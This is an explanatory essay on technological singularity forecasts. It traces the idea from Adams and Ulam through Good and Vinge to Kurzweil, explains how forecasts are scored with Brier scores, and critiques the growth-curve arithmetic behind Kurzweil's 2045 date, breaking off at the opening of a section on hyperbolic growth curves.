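# Singularity forecasts, technological determinism and scenario planning

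## Singularity forecasts and how a forecast is judged

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress becomes so fast or so alien that it transforms human affairs. Most people who predict one expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, either because machines outthink people or because people join their minds to machines. The idea circulated among mathematicians and science-fiction writers for decades before it reached the general public, largely through the books of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist at Google. Kurzweil predicts that it will happen in 2045.

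Some forecasters add that no human decision could prevent the singularity. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. Planners in governments and companies tend to want a way to prepare for a singularity without assuming it will happen. Both positions depend on what forecasters mean by "singularity" and on whether their forecasts are specific enough to be checked against events.

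### What the word has meant

The idea of a singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to us. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own. It gives no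 date for the singularity and does not mention intelligent machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to singularity forecasts in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

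Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, described the singularity as a limit on what anyone can foresee. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He had noticed the problem when writing fiction, because a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, in a world readers could still follow, needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded". He listed four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their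 users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both thought the situation would become unknowable, but that for him the reason was always that technology had made something smarter than a human being.

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a merger of people and machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny machines will connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He writes that this change is hard to comprehend now, but that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up with it. Vinge argues that nobody with an ordinary brain can follow events after the singularity. Kurzweil agrees, but he expects most people to have enhanced brains by then.

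Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the singularity. He divides these accounts into two families according to whose intelligence grows. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence, while in the other, people become superintelligent and overcome disease and ageing. Fisher and Severini cite a count by the researcher Anders Sandberg of at least nine overlapping conceptions.

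Two people who both predict "a singularity by 2045" may be predicting different things, which matters when judging their forecasts. Suppose that in 2045 machines far surpass people at everything, but nobody's brain is connected to the cloud. Good and Vinge would have described the event correctly, but Kurzweil would have missed the part he calls the Singularity.

### What Kurzweil forecasts for 2029 and 2045

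Kurzweil makes two dated claims. The earlier one is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil made the prediction in 1999 and repeated it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and again in a 2024 book. The 2024 book also mentions his bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil calls much harder than other versions of the test. Elsewhere he has made a broader claim for 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include plumbing and surgery as well as conversation.

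Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the date in his forecast but changed how large an increase in intelligence he predicts. In *A singularity q + a*, which accompanied the 2005 book, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A few lines later, he wrote that the intelligence of future civilisation would be multiplied "trillions-fold". By 2017, in remarks that appear in *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he was predicting that people would multiply their own effective intelligence a billion times by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, he predicted that minds would be extended "many millions-fold by 2045", and he used "millionfold" in his summary of the book in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*.

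Kurzweil's 2005 figure of a billion is a thousand times his 2024 figure of a million. In 2005 he estimated that information technologies doubled in power about every year, so a thousandfold increase would take about ten years. At the sixteen-month doubling time he gives for computing in 2024, it would take more than thirteen. A forecaster who applied either rate consistently and made the predicted event a thousand times smaller should also have moved the date. Kurzweil might answer that the figures measure different things, since the 2005 figure compares one year's machines with the whole of humanity and the 2024 figure compares a mind with itself. That is true, but it leaves unclear which figure is the forecast.

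Kurzweil appears to have stood by both dates in 2026. In September, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to his decades-old forecast for about 2029 and still expected the merger, with its millionfold gain, by 2045. That report is second-hand, and the latest statement in his own words is from a 2024 interview with the American radio programme Science Friday. He said then that the 2029 milestone would probably arrive sooner and, of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction".

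The 2024 book treats GPT-4 and Gemini as the leading AI systems, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Besides answering questions in a chat window, AI systems in December 2026 carry out long software jobs largely on their own and help researchers prove new mathematical results.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it has no value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Many curves of technical progress have no such point. Whether a curve has one depends on how its doubling time changes.

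Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while the doubling time of hyperbolic growth keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The exponential one doubles every ten years. Each doubling of the hyperbolic one takes half as long as the doubling before, and since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. After t years the exponential quantity is 2^(t/10) and the hyperbolic quantity is 20/(20 − t).

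| Size reached | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 18.75 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 19.98 |
| about a million | year 200 | ten minutes before the end of year 20 |
| infinity | never | year 20 |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart early on. At year 5, the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, a gap that errors in rough historical data could easily hide.

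Kurzweil claims that technology as a whole advances exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. This law of accelerating returns belongs in the middle column. In the 2024 book, he writes that the word "singularity" is a metaphor, because exponential growth does not imply infinity. Vinge called the event "an exponential runaway", but he described ever more intelligent entities appearing "on a still-shorter time scale", which is closer to the right-hand column.

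A hyperbolic formula implies a specific date, year 20 in the table, and anyone who accepts the formula has to accept the date. (No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail somewhere before then.) An exponential curve has no special year that could supply a date. It has the same shape at every point, and it is a straight line when plotted on a scale where each step up means ten times more. The place where it appears to bend depends on how the axes are drawn, so it has no "sharply steepening part", which Kurzweil writes that the world entered in the early 2020s.

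A forecaster who uses an exponential curve has to choose a threshold, and that choice determines the date. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the research group AI Impacts asked why the threshold should be a billion times all human intelligence. By Kurzweil's figures, humanity would add computing power equal to all living human brains every year from the early 2030s. AI Impacts could not see why this would not profoundly disrupt human life if the larger amount in the mid-2040s would. The billion might serve as an upper limit, a level by which something drastic should already have happened. In that case, 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity rather than its expected date.

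### How to score a forecast

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a given time, with a stated or implied probability. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, which planners use to test their plans without claiming it will happen. Both may describe the year 2045 in detail, but only the forecast can be judged right or wrong when that year comes.

Weather forecasters were early to face the problem of scoring forecasts, because a 70 percent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure now called the Brier score. It records each forecast as a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between the two over many forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

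Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to events that happen half the time. When an event happens, the error is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. When it does not, the error is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. The average squared error is 0.41. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would get 0.25, a lower and therefore better score, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

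The overconfident forecaster in this example lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 90 percent chance, about nine in ten of them happen. Calibration alone does not show that a forecaster knows anything useful, because someone who says 50 percent before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated. Forecasts must also be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that they have to beat.

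Ulam's obituary of von Neumann contains a good example of a baseline. In the late 1920s von Neumann was a *Privatdozent*, a junior lecturer, in Germany, and most of his fellow lecturers expected to become professors soon. He worked out that about three professorships would open within three years and that there were forty lecturers, so the baseline chance was three in forty, or 7.5 percent. If all forty had put their own chances at 90 percent and three had succeeded, their Brier score would have been 0.75. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals and gave each of them 7.5 percent would have had a better score, 0.07. Predictive value is the degree to which a forecast or method beats such a baseline on questions that events can settle.

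The same obituary shows how someone can gain a reputation for foresight without having their forecasts scored. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the lead-up to the Second World War and its course were "amazingly correct". He also recorded a miss. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, but none came. Ulam did not list the guesses or give their probabilities, so nobody can now work out whether von Neumann forecast better than a well-informed newspaper reader.

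Good's forecast can be scored because he defined the machine, set a deadline at the end of the twentieth century, and put the odds above one half. No such machine was built by then. If "more probable than not" meant 60 percent, his Brier score was 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent. One miss at 60 percent doesn't prove bad judgement, since four in ten such forecasts should fail. Assessing a forecaster's judgement takes many forecasts, and someone who forecasts a singularity makes only one about the singularity itself.

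### Putting the 2045 claim to the test

Kurzweil's 2029 claim meets these requirements fairly well, at least in its Turing-test form. It has a deadline, a procedure that both sides of a bet have agreed on, and rival forecasts to compare it with. One of these, which he cites in his 2024 book, is a 2018 survey of AI experts whose combined answer put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060.

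It is hard to say what anyone would measure in 2045 to check Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will multiply a millionfold. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because engineers can count operations per second. But Kurzweil reports that a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and nobody concludes that the owners of computers became 11,200 times more intelligent. IQ scores don't work either, because they place a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average. The scale has no true zero, so 150 is not one and a half times 100, and "a million times" has no meaning on it. Eden goes further and treats the failure of such tests as part of what superintelligence is, arguing that the traditional measure becomes meaningless for minds that far beyond ours. If he is right, such tests could not confirm Kurzweil's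 prediction even if it came true.

An examiner could instead use a countable measure, such as the number of people whose brains exchange signals with computers in the cloud, which Kurzweil expects to become possible in the 2030s. That would test the merger but not the factor of a million, and the test would be the examiner's choice rather than Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is imprecise. He writes both "around 2045" and "by 2045", and *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in Nautilus, takes his 2024 book to mean some time in the 2040s. It is therefore unclear whether an arrival in 2051 would count as a hit. Vinge was more careful. He noted that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, and to avoid the same ambiguity he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no percentage,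 but his forecast has fixed start and end years.

Kurzweil does not give a probability for his 2045 date. "I set the date", he wrote in 2005, and in 2024 he wrote that long-term trends suggest the Singularity "will happen around 2045". If he meant that he was certain, his Brier score would be 0 if he is right and 1, the worst possible, if he is wrong. If he meant 90 percent, it would be 0.01 or 0.81. How heavily a miss would count against him therefore depends on the reader's guess about which he meant. He also writes that life on earth will be profoundly better by 2045 if humanity meets the challenges, but that its survival is in question if it fails, so both a golden age and a catastrophe would fit his forecast.

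The claim also lacks a useful baseline. "The recent trend continues" is a sensible baseline for the price of computing, and Kurzweil predicts the same thing, so a correct price curve in 2045 would not support his forecast of a singularity. "No singularity this year" has been right every year so far, but that rule is no help with an event that can happen only once. Any case for trusting the date has to rest on the argument that produces it or on the forecaster's record on other questions.

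Kurzweil fills chapters with what lies beyond the singularity, which seems to contradict the idea that nobody can see past it. He answered this objection in the 2005 questions and answers, saying that we can reason about black holes without having been inside one, and can likewise reach useful conclusions about the singularity. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because physicists have equations, tested outside black holes, that continue across the boundary. Nobody has a theory of societies tested to that standard, let alone one that would carry over to minds unlike any that have existed. In 2024 Kurzweil conceded that we cannot say with confidence what life after the singularity will be like. Vinge also wrote several pages about what lies beyond it, describing minds that copy, merge and resize themselves, despite his own rule that nobody can see that far.

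In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection of posts from an online debate about Vinge's idea, one participant took a middle position. Ants understand almost nothing about people but might still predict a few simple things about them, so people might predict a few simple things about their successors. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the singularity is an opaque wall to prediction. Forecasts would still get worse with distance, as they ordinarily do, and descriptions of the world after 2045 would have to meet the same standards as any other forecast or else serve as scenarios.

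Vinge and Kurzweil both made checkable predictions about the period before the singularity. Vinge said that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work. He also said that if his forecast failed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complexity of design, and no runaway would follow. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that within the coming decade simple links between brains and computers would affect daily life about as much as smartphones do now, which people can check in the mid-2030s.

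## How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by projecting how much computing power a dollar will buy, estimating how much a human brain has, and picking the year whose new computers will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. His argument assumes that computing power per dollar grows exponentially or faster, and that another computing technology takes over when one reaches its limits. It also assumes that a brain's computing power can be expressed in calculations per second, and that machines with that much computing power will develop matching intelligence.

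### Computing power per dollar

The mathematics of the law of accelerating returns is short. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, uses three quantities: V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1 · W

He also assumes that engineers add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, since they design new computers with the help of existing ones:

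dW/dt = c2 · V

Together these give dW/dt = c1 · c2 · W. Knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially, and so does computing power.

The historical data turned out to be steeper than that. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, and got a curve that bent upwards. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. To explain the bend he added spending on computers, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too: N = c3 · e^(c4·t). More machines in use means more knowledge gained, so that dW/dt = c2 · N · V. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book of that year, works this through:

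dW/dt = c1 · c2 · c3 · e^(c4·t) · W

The growth rate of W, previously constant, now grows exponentially, so W is a double exponential, proportional to exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4) · e^(c4·t)]. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but W never reaches infinity.

Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to the twentieth-century machines. For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it reads

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

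and gives the following values.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 49 months |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |

The weakest part of the derivation is its assumption about spending. Kurzweil gets the second exponential only by assuming that spending on computing (N) grows exponentially, but it cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Once N levels off, the equation reduces to an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time.

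In the appendix, Kurzweil derives the same curve another way. He argues that a network with n users has a value proportional to n · log(n). If knowledge benefits from a similar network effect, then dW/dt = W + W · ln(W), which yields a double exponential. He gives no evidence that knowledge has such an effect. He rejects steeper equations such as dW/dt = W², which reach infinity on a set date, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy and thinks the data fit a double exponential.

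Even plain exponential growth depends on a special assumption, that r is exactly 1 in the general equation dW/dt = k · W^r. If r is slightly lower, the doubling time lengthens, and if it is slightly higher, W reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge solution" because there is no obvious reason for r to take that exact value. Kurzweil argues that his assumption is conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit technique and a better processor design each speed up a computer by their own factor. That is a reason to put r above 1, but there is also a reason to put it below 1 if new ideas get harder to find as engineers use up the easy ones.

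The fitted formula implies that the computing power a dollar buys should have grown about 49,000-fold between 2005 and 2021, and 220,000-fold by 2023. Kurzweil's 2024 book puts the gain by the early 2020s at about 11,200-fold. The doubling time, which he gave as one year in 2001, should have kept shrinking, but the book puts it at sixteen months.

Data on AI training support a similar conclusion. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, a doubling time of nearly two years. Training costs include more than chips, so this is only a rough guide to hardware, but it does not support a doubling time of eleven months. Computing power per dollar has kept growing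 exponentially, but without the extra acceleration in Kurzweil's formula.

### When one technology levels off

Exponential growth in nature usually ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run out of food, and their numbers follow an S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows such a curve. He argues that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially, because engineers move to a new method as the old one nears its limit. In computing he counts five methods since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Fisher and Severini describe this as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than those before it, so that together the curves trace an exponential.

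The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every two years, a trend called Moore's law that some in the industry regarded as a target. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. He predicted that three-dimensional computing, perhaps with carbon nanotubes, would then take over. AI processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack some of their parts in layers. Growth since 2001 has therefore come mostly from the fifth method, integrated circuits, lasting longer than he expected, and his prediction about what would replace it has yet to be tested.

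Four past handovers are also a small sample from which to infer a law. Nothing about vacuum tubes guaranteed that the transistor would be ready when engineers needed it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responds that computation has physical limits, but that they are far above anything his forecast requires. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat. Engineers may reach a lower limit first, set by what they can work out how to build or what their customers will pay for.

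The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole cascade is one large S-curve. Around 2002 he collected 28 milestones in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, starting with the Big Bang and ending in about 1990 with a cluster that includes the internet. Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* how he turned them into numbers. He assumed that all 28 were about equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone added is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. An exponential and an S-curve fit the results about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the most recent point. The two curves give very different forecasts for the next five milestones.

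| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis reports that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential occurred. But he decides what counts as a milestone, and he requires it to be as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone else might count the AI systems of the past few years as one. Four of the exponential's five milestones would still be missing, but milestone 29 would have arrived well before 2033, the date predicted by the S-curve.

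Kurzweil's standard answer is that only individual technologies level off. This does not meet the objection, because Modis fitted his curve to a sequence that already includes the shifts from one technology to the next. The problem with Modis's case is that an S-curve's ceiling is very hard to detect while the curve is still far below it. Let x be a quantity that grows exponentially. An S-curve with ceiling K has the height K · x/(1 + x), which is almost the same as the exponential K · x while x is small. When the S-curve has reached the fraction p = x/(1 + x) of its ceiling, its height divided by the exponential's is 1/(1 + x), which equals 1 − p.

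An S-curve at 5 percent of its ceiling is only 5 percent below the exponential that matches its early growth, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent below. Kurzweil's data on computers span about fourteen powers of ten, and a 10 percent gap is about a twentieth of one power, too small to see among 49 scattered machines. Yet the slowdown may be close, because an S-curve takes only a little over four of its early doubling times to rise from 5 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent. With a doubling time of sixteen months, that is less than six years.

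The smoothness of Kurzweil's curves therefore does not rule out a ceiling, but Modis cannot say with any confidence where the ceiling is. He set one too low when he forecast that internet use in the United States would level off at 72 percent of the population. It is now above 90 percent.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models the cascade. The researchers took the cumulative number of well-known AI systems for each year from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the sum of three S-curves to it, one for each historical wave of AI. In this fit, the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that the singularity is unlikely to arrive in the foreseeable future.

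The three S-curves fit the past much better than a single exponential does, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But a log-periodic power law, a formula best known from attempts to predict when financial bubbles will burst, scored almost as well on the same test (168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better). The data also stop in 2023, when the current wave had reached only about two fifths of its ceiling by the model's estimate. The model counts systems regardless of what they can do, so a system that proves theorems counts the same as a checkers program from the 1950s.

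The three waves have estimated ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Kurzweil describes this pattern, a series of S-curves, each taller than the last. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to begin before the third runs out, as happened with the earlier ones. Their forecast for 2035 to 2040 leaves that wave out, and a curve fitted to the first three cannot be used to predict when the fourth will start or how high it will rise.

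### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil supports the claim that technology as a whole accelerates with charts of milestones, some based on Modis's 28. The best known, "Countdown to Singularity" in the 2005 book, shows major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

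Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) called Kurzweil's hardware and software trends "pretty indisputable" but took issue with his chart of ever more frequent inventions. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) warned of data selection in his plots and credited the point to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The objection is that people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so any list of milestones will include more recent ones, whether or not the pace of invention has increased.

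Suppose a historian lists one event from each of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian using the same rule in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the countdown ending in 1900. One corner of the chart must be empty, because an event from 50 years ago cannot yet have been followed by one 500 years later. The opposite corner, for ancient events that followed each other quickly, stays empty because compilers merge such events or don't know about them.

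Drawing on many lists, as Modis did, removes the quirks of individual authors but not the bias towards the present, since every author wrote at about the same time. The acceleration may well be real. *Can Intelligence Explode?* quotes an estimate that the world economy has doubled every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, sixty times faster than in the farming era, and people can at least try to measure economic output. The milestone chart adds little to that evidence, and it has no connection with 2045, because its line runs towards the year in which someone drew it.

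Kurzweil also gives a rate for technical progress in general. In 2001 he wrote that this rate was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He did not say how to measure a year of progress. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess reads a similar statement in the 2005 book as saying that progress will double in fourteen years and then again in seven, and argues that taking it literally soon leads to absurdity. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028, which Kurzweil's own equations rule out.

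### How much computing a brain does

To compare computers with people, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how many calculations the brain performs per second. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16. In the 2005 book he instead estimated how much computing it takes to reproduce what one part of the brain does, then scaled up to the whole brain.

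The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so matching the whole brain would take roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Lloyd Watts, who builds models of hearing, estimated that locating a sound takes 10^11 calculations per second. At least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons do this, which also implies a total of about 10^14. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, which scales up to 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil rounds these estimates up to 10^16. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19.

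Kurzweil regards the agreement between the three methods as a sign that they are right. But all three start from regions that process sensory input or coordinate movement, and assume that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of work per gram or per neuron. If that assumption is wrong, all three estimates are wrong.

Kurzweil's better answer is that the exact figure hardly matters. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, he writes, the Singularity would come "only about eight years" later. An error by a factor of a million would delay it by 15 years, and a factor of a billion by 21. These delays assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at 16 months, the ten doublings in a factor of a thousand would take about 13 years, and a factor of a billion would take 40.

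Thirteen years is still a small shift for so large an error. Even the gap between the lowest and highest figures in the book, 10^14 and 10^19, a factor of 100,000, moves the date by only about 22 years. This counts in the method's favour, because few forecasting methods could tolerate so much uncertainty about a central quantity.

### The sum that gives 2045

With 10^16 calculations per second for each brain, and a world population rounded up to ten billion, humanity has 10^26. Kurzweil then works out how much new computing power the world will build in a year. In 2005 he put annual spending on computation at more than $100 billion and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. (The appendix to the same book says that it was already about a trillion.)

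| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Spending per year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Number of $1,000 purchases | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| New computing power per year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil adds that special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10^20 per $1,000.

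The arithmetic is correct. By the mid-2040s, on his figures, $1,000 buys as much computing power as all of humanity has. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so a year's spending buys a billion times that much. Kurzweil used no theory of how societies change to get that number, and someone who thought a thousandfold expansion of intelligence was profound enough to count as the Singularity would get an earlier date from the same table.

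AI Impacts found a smaller problem in the calculation. Kurzweil wants to compare the computing power of machines with that of people, but he counts only the computers built in one year, when he should count all those in use. If computers last a few years, the total is a few times his figure, a difference of one or two doublings.

The book's own formula gives a later date than 2045. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 at around 2049. For 2045 the formula gives about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make that year's new computers 24 million times as powerful as humanity, not the billion times that the book uses to define the date. Four years is a small discrepancy in a forecast of this kind, although the book does name a single year.

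A larger problem is the speed the table requires. For computing power per dollar to rise from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s, it has to double 30 times in about fourteen years, or once every five or six months. Starting from the higher figure of 10^20, it has to double 20 times, or about once every eight months. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months, which is at least twice as long.

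In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. If it did, reaching 10^26 would take another 33 doublings. That would happen in 2047 if each doubling took eight months, in 2069 if it took sixteen, and in about 2089 if it took the 23 months that Epoch AI's training figures imply. Each month added to the doubling time delays the date by almost three years. Because the forecast assumes such steep growth, its date changes little even with a large error about the brain, but is sensitive to a modest error in the growth rate.

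### From computation to intelligence

The table counts calculations, which measure only hardware. Kurzweil calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient, because a computer also needs the right software. In 2005 he expected the software about a decade after the hardware, mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. He pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as was the size of the databases that researchers built from the scans. AI Impacts objects that he never compares the pace of software progress with that of hardware or expresses it in years, so readers cannot tell whether the software will arrive on time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

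Kurzweil's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. Companies built today's AI systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without copying a scanned brain. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar approach as an alternative in his 2001 essay. He wrote that people could train massively parallel neural networks, and that computers would learn to read on their own by the second decade of the century and could then read all of the world's literature. He was wrong that copying the brain was the most compelling option, but right that abundant computing power would make capable software much easier to produce.

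The 2045 claim also assumes that intelligence is proportional to computing power, so a billion times the calculations make a billion times the intelligence. By that measure, every human brain, including John von Neumann's, has the same intelligence, 10^16. Kurzweil argues that this measure underestimates machines, because they share what they learn, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. But AI Impacts points out that machines can have some advantages over people without having an advantage overall.

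Prices now provide some evidence on how fast software and hardware improve together. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of computing has fallen about a sixth as fast, so most of the gain must come from better models, smaller models and competition between sellers.

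This is far faster than the hardware growth Kurzweil projected, which suggests that his method leaves out most of the recent progress. Rougher evidence suggests that costs have fallen at about the same 13-fold rate since late 2021, which makes the trend an ordinary exponential rather than his double exponential. For any one level of performance, the fall slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this happens because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, then lose that premium to competition.

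Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a much slower decline using the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers. The index covers AI text and code models of every quality on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that list prices per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge) fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but that part of the study includes only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so it cannot refute that estimate. A 40 percent fall cuts prices by a factor of 1.7 in a year, compared with 13 in Epoch AI's measure, so extending the two trends for twenty years would produce very different forecasts.

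Neither rate converts into Kurzweil's units. When the cost of a 75 percent score falls 700-fold, the same money buys 700 times as many answers of the same quality. Whether that makes the buyer 700 times more intelligent depends on how much many ordinary answers are worth compared with a few that nobody could have produced before.

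## Growth curves that reach infinity on a set date

A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity on a finite date, unlike Kurzweil's exponential curves, and that date can be read as the date of a singularity. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the history of population, economic output and evolution, and one of the earliest dates they obtained was Friday 13 November 2026.

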